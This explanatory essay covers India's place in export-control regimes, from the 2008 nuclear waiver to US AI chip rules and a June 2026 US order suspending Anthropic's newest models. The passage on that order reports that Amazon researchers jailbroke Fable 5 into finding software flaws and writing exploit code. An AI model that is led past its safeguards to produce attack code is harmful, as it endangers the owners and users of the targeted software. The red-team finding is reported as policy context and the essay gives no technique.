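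The waiver gave the doubters only part of what they wanted. The Nuclear Suppliers Group based it on India's promises, "without prejudice to national positions thereon". If a member thinks India has broken a promise, the group meets to discuss it, but a nuclear test would not end trade automatically. These terms allowed each side to describe the waiver differently. Varadarajan (2008), in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*, reported from Vienna that many governments cited assurances about sensitive technology and linked the decision to India's compliance.

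Prime Minister Manmohan Singh said the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver marked the end of India's nuclear isolation "and of the technology denial regime" (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008). He was right about reactor fuel, but it was too early to say the same of other technology because several Indian bodies were still on the Entity List.

| Subject | What India gave | What India kept |
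|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Permanent inspection of 14 power reactors | Eight uninspected power reactors and the breeder programme |
| Testing | A renewed promise not to test | Freedom to change its mind, since it did not sign the CTBT |
| Bomb material | Support for talks on a treaty to end production | Continued production in the meantime |
| Inspection powers | An extra protocol giving the IAEA more information | A narrower version than most countries accept |
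| Exports | Adherence to NSG and MTCR guidelines; no transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries without it | Its own licensing decisions |
| Legal status | No formal recognition as a nuclear-weapon state | Its weapons, and its refusal to join the NPT |

### Did the waiver weaken the rules?

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision to grant the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The American group rejected the Bush administration's claim that the waiver would bring India into the non-proliferation mainstream.

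WILPF, a women's peace organisation, argued that the deal broke Article I of the NPT, under which nuclear-weapon states must not help others to make nuclear weapons "in any way". It also cited a 1995 decision by the treaty's members to require full-scope safeguards for new nuclear supply. The second argument is stronger because the deal plainly departed from that decision, though the decision was a political commitment and not part of the treaty. The Article I argument works only if fuel for an inspected power station helps a weapons programme elsewhere.

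Critics believed that letting India import nuclear fuel would help it build more bombs. India did not have enough uranium for both its power stations and its weapons, so importing fuel for the power stations would let it use more of its own uranium for weapons. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam also made this argument in December 2005, when he publicly advised the government to classify as many reactors as possible as civilian.

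The size of India's arsenal gives the prediction only weak support. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 at the start of 2025, or around seven more a year. Over the same period, the arsenal of Pakistan, which got no waiver, grew from about 60 to about 170. India's arsenal grew steadily and might have grown at a similar pace without the deal. But warhead counts don't show how much uranium or plutonium India has in reserve, so they don't rule out that imports helped.

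Talbott feared that other countries would demand exceptions of their own, a likelihood he discussed in a 2006 interview with Gwertzman. Pakistan asked for one but did not get it. China then agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan anyway. It said that an agreement made before it joined the NSG in 2004 covered them, which several members doubted. China might have sold the reactors in any case, but the waiver made it harder for Washington to object. No country has left the NPT to follow India's example.

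Supporters of the waiver replied that the old rule had neither stopped India from building weapons nor persuaded it to join the treaty, and had left Indian-built power reactors closed to inspectors. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, backed the deal because it would widen inspection. India also agreed to follow the suppliers' export rules, which mattered after Pakistan's A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

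The waiver's supporters have the better case on India's conduct, because India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998 and has kept the promised reactors under inspection. The critics were right that the waiver made the rules less equal. It gave a country that had refused to join the NPT much of the trade that others had earned by renouncing the bomb, partly because India was large, democratic and useful against China. India didn't win the equality that Jaswant Singh had demanded either, since, as Weiss notes in *India and the NPT*, it is still not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

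### Uranium came, but few reactors

India bought uranium from France, Russia, Kazakhstan and later Canada, which had cut India off after the 1974 test. The average output of India's reactors, which had fallen to about half of capacity, recovered quickly and passed 80 per cent in 2013–14. Most of the reactors could not have run on imported fuel before the waiver, so it is easy to credit the waiver with this gain.

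After the waiver, Russia started building four more reactors at Kudankulam, but by the end of 2025 no American or French company had started building one in India. French plans for six large reactors at Jaitapur, on the west coast, and American plans for six at Kovvada, on the east coast, had been under negotiation for years. The government had hoped for 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020. India had about 4 gigawatts at the time of the waiver and still has less than half of the target.

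One obstacle was the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, which parliament passed in 2010. Most countries make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident, so suppliers don't need to insure themselves against one. India's law capped the operator's liability at 15 billion rupees but let the operator recover money from a supplier if defective equipment had caused the accident. Parliament included this provision because a gas leak from an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people in 1984, and in June 2010 an Indian court had given the plant's Indian managers only two-year sentences.

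American suppliers would not accept the risk, even after the government announced an insurance fund in 2015. Other obstacles included the high cost of foreign designs, local protests at several sites, and the bankruptcy of the American company Westinghouse in 2017. But for 15 years after the 2010 act, India's own liability law did more to keep American reactors out than any foreign export control did.

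In December 2025, Parliament replaced the act with the SHANTI Act, which also ended the state's near-monopoly on nuclear power by letting private companies build and run reactors. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the damage on purpose. The highest cap on an operator's liability is 30 billion rupees. The new law removes the suppliers' main legal complaint, but it leaves accident victims more dependent on the operator and the state.

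American controls on India's nuclear laboratories remained for more than 16 years after the waiver. The United States removed nine Indian space and defence bodies from the Entity List in January 2011, but kept the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research and Indian Rare Earths, a state mining company, on it until January 2025. In March 2025 the US Energy Department allowed the American company Holtec to share its small-reactor design with three companies in India.

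Indian officials can fairly cite the delay as evidence that friendly political relations do not quickly change a licensing list. One reason for the delay, though, was that the Bhabha centre works on weapons as well as civilian research, and the 2008 waiver covered only India's inspected civilian plants.

### Three memberships and a refusal

In 2010 President Barack Obama endorsed India's entry into all four supplier groups. India joined the MTCR in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. It had hoped to join the MTCR a year earlier, but Italy reportedly held up its entry during a quarrel over two Italian marines whom India had arrested for killing fishermen.

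Membership helped India in modest ways. India and Russia could more easily extend the range of BrahMos, their jointly built cruise missile, beyond the group's 300-kilometre threshold, and India gained a say in rules that other countries had once set for it.

India formally applied to the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that new members belong to the NPT. It wanted the group first to agree on criteria for all countries outside the treaty, then to consider each application. India had reason to suspect that China meant this to help Pakistan, its close partner, or at least to keep India from joining before Pakistan. If India joined first, it could use the consensus rule to keep Pakistan out permanently.

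Besides China, several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had doubts about admitting a country outside the treaty, and the group's guidance lists NPT membership among the factors to consider. India replied that these factors are not strict conditions, and that France had helped to found the group before joining the treaty. In 2008, however, other governments had dropped their objections under American pressure. China has been the most persistent opponent since 2016, and India is still outside the group.

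China does not belong to any of the three groups that India joined. This suggests that by 2016 Western suppliers no longer obstructed India as a bloc, and that the main obstacle was China, a rival with a veto.

India loses less from this exclusion than the diplomatic effort might suggest, because the 2008 waiver already lets it buy reactors and fuel. Its main disadvantage is that it has no vote when the group changes its rules. In June 2011 the NSG agreed that members should sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries in the NPT. Indian officials saw this as taking back part of the waiver, though the practical harm was small because India already had both technologies.

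### India's own export controls

In his 1998 draft letter, Talbott asked India to adopt the control lists of all four supplier groups and to stop trying to "de-legitimize" them. India has gone further on this request than on any other he made.

India's export licensing list is called SCOMET (special chemicals, organisms, materials, equipment and technologies). Indian companies need a licence to export anything on it, usually from the Directorate General of Foreign Trade, or from the atomic energy department for nuclear items. A 2005 law on weapons of mass destruction added a "catch-all" rule, which bars exporters from selling any item, listed or not, that they know the buyer intends to use in such a weapon. American officials had used the same approach against Indian laboratories.

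American pressure was only one reason for the 2005 law. The UN Security Council had required all countries to adopt such controls the year before, and India itself feared that weapons technology would reach Pakistan or terrorist groups. In 2017, India expanded its export control list to match Wassenaar's, months before it joined.

India now stops other countries' shipments as well as licensing its own exports. In February 2020, customs officers at Kandla, a port in western India, seized an industrial autoclave, a pressurised oven with many civilian uses, from a ship travelling from China to Karachi. Indian experts concluded that it could help make solid-fuel missile motors. China said it was a heat-treatment furnace for civilian use. Indian officials did not accept this, though India had given a similar explanation, also rejected, about a rocket engine in 1992.

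India has not adopted every control its partners want. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned more than a dozen Indian companies, accusing them of supplying Russia's war effort in Ukraine with goods such as electronics and aircraft parts. India's foreign ministry replied that the companies had broken no Indian law.

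## How have American controls on AI chips treated India?

American chip controls have worried India more than they have restricted it. The first controls, from 2022, did not affect ordinary sales to India. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule capped India and more than a hundred other countries at roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs each, with large exceptions. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply. As of December 2026, Indian companies can generally import the best American chips without a licence, though they may need one to rent them out to Chinese or Russian customers.

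### Controls aimed at China

In October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, began requiring licences for advanced chips sold to China and for the machines that make them. BIS feared that Chinese military and intelligence services would use AI to design weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and monitor citizens. Chinese companies then bought chips through subsidiaries in other countries. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

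The 2023 extension did not apply to India, because India was in none of the country groups it covered. The Commerce Department had put India on a list of close partners, Country Group A:5, in August 2018, citing India's recent entry into the Wassenaar Arrangement. Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, received its first large shipment of Nvidia's H100 chips in early 2024.

The United States also promised to work with Congress to lower barriers to exporting high-performance computing to India when the two governments launched an initiative on critical and emerging technology in January 2023. This nearly reversed the American position of the 1980s, when the United States refused to sell India the supercomputer India wanted.

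### India in the second tier

The AI Diffusion Rule used a shorter list instead of the 2018 one. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement for some destinations. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the arms-embargoed countries, which include China and Russia. Those countries and Macau could expect refusal. All other countries, including India, fell into a middle group that became known as the second tier.

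BIS chose the 18 partners by two tests. Their governments had to have measures to prevent technology from being diverted, and their companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. BIS did not explain which test India had failed. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were also in the second tier, so the rule did not single out India.

The tiers applied to companies as well as places. An Indian company would still have needed a licence to put chips in a data centre in London, while a British company would not.

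Chips could reach India in four ways:

- A buyer could import a small quantity each year without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the chips' final owner, so the exemption did not cover purchases through distributors.
- For larger orders, the seller could apply for a licence. BIS would normally approve applications until India reached its national cap for 2025 to 2027, and then refuse them. The cap could double if the Indian government gave Washington security assurances.
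- An Indian data-centre operator could apply to become a "national validated end user", with a much larger allowance of its own.
- An American cloud company could apply for a single approval covering most of the world. It could then place up to 7 per cent of its total AI computing power in any one second-tier country, and up to 25 per cent in all of them together. At least half had to stay in the United States.

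The last two routes mattered most for India's total supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a set of official answers, confirms that chips sent to approved operators did not count towards the national cap.

### From processing power to chips

The rule measured its limits in total processing performance (TPP) rather than in chips. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

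1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

India's national cap was 790 million TPP, so in H100s it came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Each newer chip uses up more of an allowance. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) estimated that an operator allowed 100,000 H100s could install only about 43,500 of Nvidia's later B200s. The last column below uses the same ratio.

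| Allowance | Million TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 740 |
| National cap, 2025–27 | 790 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| National cap with government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | 43,500 |
| Approved Indian operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 43,500 |
| Approved Indian operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 117,000 |
| Approved Indian operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 139,000 |

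The national cap and the operators' allowances were both cumulative totals for the three years. Even specialist sources misreported these limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules* described the 50,000 as an annual figure, which would have tripled the cap. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence institute, put an approved operator's final allowance at "around 5 million TPP", enough for about 320 H100s, when its own table showed 5 billion.

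The exceptions were large enough to let India import far more chips than the national cap allowed. If 30 Indian companies each imported 1,700 H100s as small orders, they would bring in 51,000 in a year without using any of the cap. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could install 70,000 in India. The rule set no limit on how many Indian operators could win approval.

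### Would the cap have held India back?

India's public plans would at first have fitted under the cap. In March 2024 the government approved a programme to provide at least 10,000 GPUs, and by the end of January 2025, two weeks after the rule came out, it had lined up 18,693. Yotta alone was aiming for 32,768 by the end of 2025. Together these last two figures slightly exceed 50,000, but they overlap because Yotta was also the public programme's largest supplier.

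The most ambitious private plan was far larger. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Reliance Industries, the conglomerate run by Mukesh Ambani, wanted to build a three-gigawatt data centre at Jamnagar in western India. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 50,000 need around 70 megawatts. Jamnagar at full size could house roughly two million. Even as an approved operator, Reliance could have filled only about 15 per cent of the site with H100s by 2027, though it was unlikely to have built most of the site by then.

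The rule's effect depended on whether Indian operators could win approval. For approval, they would have had to meet FedRAMP High, an American government standard for cloud security, along with rules on ownership, staff and supply chains. They would also have had to declare business with government or military organisations in the arms-embargoed countries. That could have been awkward for Reliance, which had reportedly just agreed to buy oil from Russia's state-controlled Rosneft for ten years.

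Takshashila emphasised how many chips an approved Indian operator could deploy, which it calculated at up to 100,000 H100s in 2025. It compared the limits with the largest known AI cluster, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had started with about that many. It was mainly concerned about planning, since buyers would have to choose between more chips and better ones.

The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, also expected little immediate effect but warned that very large data centres might have to be delayed or scaled down. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* named India among the economies that the rule harmed more than its defenders acknowledged. It argued that second-tier countries would turn to openly published AI models, a field China was coming to lead.

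The analysts who doubted that the cap would constrain India were probably right about 2025 and 2026. Their case is weaker for later years because it relies on American officials approving Indian operators promptly, and similar decisions in the nuclear and supercomputer disputes had taken years. The exceptions also favoured American companies. One approval would have let Microsoft or Google build across most of the world, while an Indian operator would have had a separate allowance for each country. An Indian start-up could have rented computing from either, but only the Indian operator's chips would have been Indian-owned.

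### The American case

The strongest argument for the rule was that a ban on selling chips to China achieves little if a Chinese company can buy thousands of them through a third country. BIS could not know which route buyers would use next. A worldwide licence requirement would let it see who was buying, while the allowances limited how many chips could be diverted through any one country. BIS worried even more about the weights of advanced models, because a thief who copied them once could send them anywhere.

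In October 2024 Bloomberg had reported such a leak from India. It said that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, had sent 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August that year, in a trade worth about $300 million. That model holds eight GPUs, so the shipments may have contained nearly 8,900, more than a sixth of the national cap later set for India. Within days of the report, the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya and other Indian companies it accused of supplying Russia's war effort.

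The Diffusion Rule might well have stopped this trade. Without a licence, a company like Shreya could have bought only enough chips for about 212 of those servers in a year, and a licence application would have drawn attention to a drug company buying AI hardware. India did not take part in Western sanctions on Russia, so the American government could not count on Indian customs officers to stop such goods. In the 1980s it had feared that an American supercomputer in India would benefit the Soviet Union. The later fear about Russia had much better evidence behind it, because shipments had been reported. But one company's sales are unlikely to have decided India's tier, because countries that did enforce the sanctions, such as Poland, were in the same tier.

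BIS also wanted to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and among close partners. It set the allowances for approved operators about 12 months, or one generation of technology, behind what it expected the leading developers to need. Buyers under the national cap would be able to build "any AI models short of the frontier". India had better grounds to object to this lag than to the number of chips, because stricter inspections could have addressed the concern about leaks, but even an Indian company with perfect security would have had to stay a year behind.

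### Repeal, and what replaced it

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and told its enforcement officers not to apply it. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Tom's Hardware, and promised a simpler one that would ensure "American AI dominance". The department also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". India shared that complaint, but others objected to the rule too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) mentions protests from the chip industry and from American allies and partners.

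India had already raised chip access in direct talks with the United States. In February 2025, a month after the rule appeared, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Donald Trump announced a technology initiative called TRUST. In a joint statement, they promised to cooperate on access to computing and processors for AI, and to produce a plan by the end of the year for building large American-supplied AI data centres in India. They also mentioned the "protections and controls" needed to safeguard the technology. In February 2026 the two countries said in a joint statement on trade that they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs. That month India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains.

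None of these documents guaranteed India any number of chips. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, reportedly reached a preliminary deal in May 2025 for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Emirates had more reason to negotiate a quota because they had needed licences since 2023, while India faced no licence requirement after the Diffusion Rule was dropped. But a promise to expand trade would give India little protection if a later administration brought the requirement back.

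American policy meanwhile shifted towards selling AI technology abroad. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing* (2026) allowed officials to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Three months later the government invited American companies to submit proposals by 30 June for AI exports it would back under its American AI Exports Program (Federal Register, 2026).

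A return to tighter rules remained possible. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that the department was preparing a new approach to chip exports but had denied that it would revive the Diffusion Rule. That rule's text stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the department stopped enforcing it, and Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure which parts still applied.

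### Do the November 2026 curbs touch India?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule when it took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It also restores the earlier licence requirements for certain country groups. The rule does not name India, and India is not in any of those groups.

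The United States chose the five countries for "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, told the Hindustan Times that the four Asian countries had served as transshipment networks (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, 2026). India and Malaysia were in the same tier in January 2025, but by November 2026 Malaysia needed licences and India did not, despite the servers sent from India to Russia.

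Another part of the rule does apply in India, because it covers data centres "wherever located". It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they cannot buy. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Russia or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, a small number for a commercial data centre. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among sites that share a network, and they may also need a licence if they take on such customers after the chips arrive.

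*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Most Indian operators will probably notice little beyond extra checks on their customers. Those with large Russian clients have more to worry about, given India's trade with Russia. Indian companies also now need licences to install chips in Singapore or Malaysia. But the curbs could help India compete for new data centres, since a Japanese or European company needs a licence to ship chips to Malaysia but generally not to India.

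India's position isn't secure, though. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Commerce Department has also said it may impose new licence requirements or import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their status in American export law. Another case like Shreya's could expose India to these measures. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule also keeps a part of the Diffusion Rule that extends American jurisdiction to many foreign-made chips wherever they are going, so Washington would not need new legal authority to control chips made in Taiwan for India.

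### Was India ever short of chips because of these rules?

There is no good evidence that American controls have denied India AI chips. The national cap never stopped a shipment, because sellers did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and by then the Commerce Department had told its officers not to enforce it. Before and after the cap, Indian companies could buy the same chips as American ones if they could pay for them and wait for delivery. Nvidia could not make enough H100s to meet demand in 2023 and early 2024, and the high price was a more serious obstacle for Indian start-ups than any American regulation.

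The main exception was the few nuclear bodies still on the Entity List, which needed licences for American chips. BIS removed them in the same week that it published the Diffusion Rule, a new restriction on AI. Their removal lifted one of the last restrictions from the nuclear era.

The rule may still have done some harm by creating uncertainty. A company planning a data centre needs to know what it can install two or three years later, and for four months no Indian operator could be sure. But the public programme kept adding GPUs throughout, and in October 2025 Google announced that it would invest $15 billion in an AI data-centre hub at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast.

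If the rule had survived, it would probably have begun to constrain Indian-owned companies in 2026. By late 2025 the public programme alone had about 38,000 processors. That would have been about three quarters of the cap if all of them were as powerful as an H100 and none belonged to approved operators. To get more processors than the cap allowed, India would have had to ask the American government to approve its data-centre companies, give assurances in return for a doubled cap, or rely on American cloud companies for the rest.

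## What did India do when advanced AI models were cut off in June 2026?

India asked the US government for protection against another cut-off and received a spoken assurance, but neither government appears to have published a written guarantee. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but India's cybersecurity agency did not get access to Mythos until around the start of November.

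### What India could use before the order

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, so the company did not release the first one, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers found the flaws. The organisations uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026).

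India's IT ministry and the software industry body Nasscom both sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model that spring, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Fewer than ten were Indian, a mix of government bodies and private companies whose names were not published.

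A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. For three days, Indian customers could use Fable 5 on the same terms as anyone else.

### The order of 12 June

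The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, almost 3 a.m. on Saturday in India. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company now needed a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

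The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. According to ThePrint's *Days after launch, Anthropic flagship AI models pulled off after US order* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

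Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known flaws. It added that no AI company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

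The government had some reason to worry, because only safeguards kept Fable 5's public users from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. But the jailbreak looks minor. When Anthropic repeated the tests, every model it tried could produce the same attack code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the Commerce Department lifted the order after the company added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

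Nationality was also a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. As written, the order would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while stopping an Indian bank from using it to check its own code.

### A new use of export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Unlike the AI chip controls of January 2025, such a letter does not require the department to publish a rule first.

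*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep goods from military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia but not India. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that regulation against all foreigners worldwide.

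It was also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counted as an export at all. The Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as not an export in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, because the user never receives the program. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to AI, since someone who queries a model never receives its weights.

The government could reply that access leaks the technology anyway, because a rival can collect huge numbers of a model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay doubts this argument because American rules already let companies share the machine-readable form of software with foreigners in the United States, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code.

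Members of the US Congress questioned the order's worldwide reach in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), and a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department did not concede the point, and S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. This was one of the more worrying details for India, because its diplomats deal mainly with the State Department, and the Commerce Department could evidently act without it.

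### Who lost access in India

The practical damage in India was probably small. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so most Indian users lost only a three-day-old product. India had 5.8 per cent of Anthropic's customers in 2025, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. Companies that had already built Fable 5 into their software had to switch to another model.

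It is harder to tell what happened to the Indian organisations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's assurance about its other models should have covered Mythos Preview, but any partner that had moved to Mythos 5 would have lost access to it. Outsiders cannot check whether any had, because the organisations have not been named.

A longer ban would have hurt India more. Greenberg Traurig warned American companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they might have to keep foreign employees and contractors away from any internal tool that sent requests to the models. Many of those contractors are Indian, because Indian IT companies write and maintain software for American clients. Even if Anthropic had found a way to restore the models for Americans alone, Indian engineers could have lost access to their clients' systems.

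### First reactions at home

Indian politicians and business leaders responded within hours. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament who leads the youth wing of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, complained that the United States had acted "overnight, without notice". He said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability" for a country of India's weight, according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026).

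Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote that "Globalisation is dead and Bharat [India] must find her own way ahead". He advised Indian organisations to use smaller models, including openly published ones from India and China. "Why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?" he asked, as quoted in IANS's *US AI export restrictions show technology is ultimate weapon* (2026).

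Vembu was unfair to Anthropic, which wanted to sell and had lost its American customers too. But he was more realistic than Surya about the alternative. He put the cost of training the latest models at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, and argued that India should look for cheaper methods instead of matching that spending.

Some users elsewhere did turn to Chinese models, as he had advised. During the shutdown the AI start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. A user who has downloaded an open model can keep running it whatever the American or Chinese government decides. But a Chinese model would be an awkward choice for the Indian government, which has its own reasons to distrust Chinese technology in sensitive systems.

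By 15 June the government was working on a plan for AI infrastructure under domestic control. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar, 2026), citing the *Economic Times*, reported that the government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. Based on the results, it would either expand the IndiaAI Mission, the public GPU programme launched in 2024, or create a new scheme. The government also wanted more data centres to keep AI processing in India.

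Data centres in India would not have been enough to help in June, because an order like Lutnick's applies to the customer's nationality, wherever the computers are. By August Anthropic was serving Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in India, but that would not protect them from such an order. India would also need a model that no American company could switch off.

### Krishnan goes to Washington

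S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington on 25 June, while the ban was still in force. He wanted to know what worried the Americans and how India could rely on their technology in future. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs", he told the ANI news agency, as quoted in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

Krishnan was satisfied with the answer, but he described it in two ways. He told ANI that the Americans would ensure that access "will not be an issue" for trusted partners. He gave the South China Morning Post a broader version, saying that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*).

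The first version depends on the United States continuing to regard India as trusted. The second covers only technology that India already has, though it sounds unconditional. American officials did not publicly confirm either. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the talks "very sensitive" and spoke of a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

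India has relied on this kind of promise before. In 1978 President Carter told its parliament that fuel for the Tarapur reactors would come, but American law stopped most of it within a few years. A spoken assurance from officials is weaker than Carter's promise, especially now that the Commerce Department has shown it can act alone.

Indian officials reacted more mildly than Surya or Vembu. Government sources told ANI on 30 June that the United States wanted some restrictions on AI before it spread widely, and that India was supporting its own models to achieve strategic autonomy. They seem to have accepted that Washington had a security concern while preparing for another cutoff.

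### What Pax Silica does for India

Krishnan was in Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to build supply chains for AI without depending on China. The State Department launched the group in December 2025. India was not among the first signatories but signed on 20 February 2026, the last day of an AI summit in New Delhi. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, treated the signing partly as a sign that India and the US were getting over their recent quarrels.

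The founding declaration refers to giving trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, from energy and chips to finished models. Helberg said at the Delhi signing that "we say no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The Commerce Department's order came less than four months later and made no exception for India or any other member.

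Bhandari (2026) had seen the weakness in March. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, he welcomed the declaration as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule but wrote that Washington would have to assure its partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted. He also expected India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States.

The June summit did not fill that gap. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity, which its American sponsors presented as favouring growth over restrictions. On the same day, no foreigner could legally use Fable 5 without a licence. The sponsors also announced $50 million in aid and a system called Pax Pass to help important AI goods move between members, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

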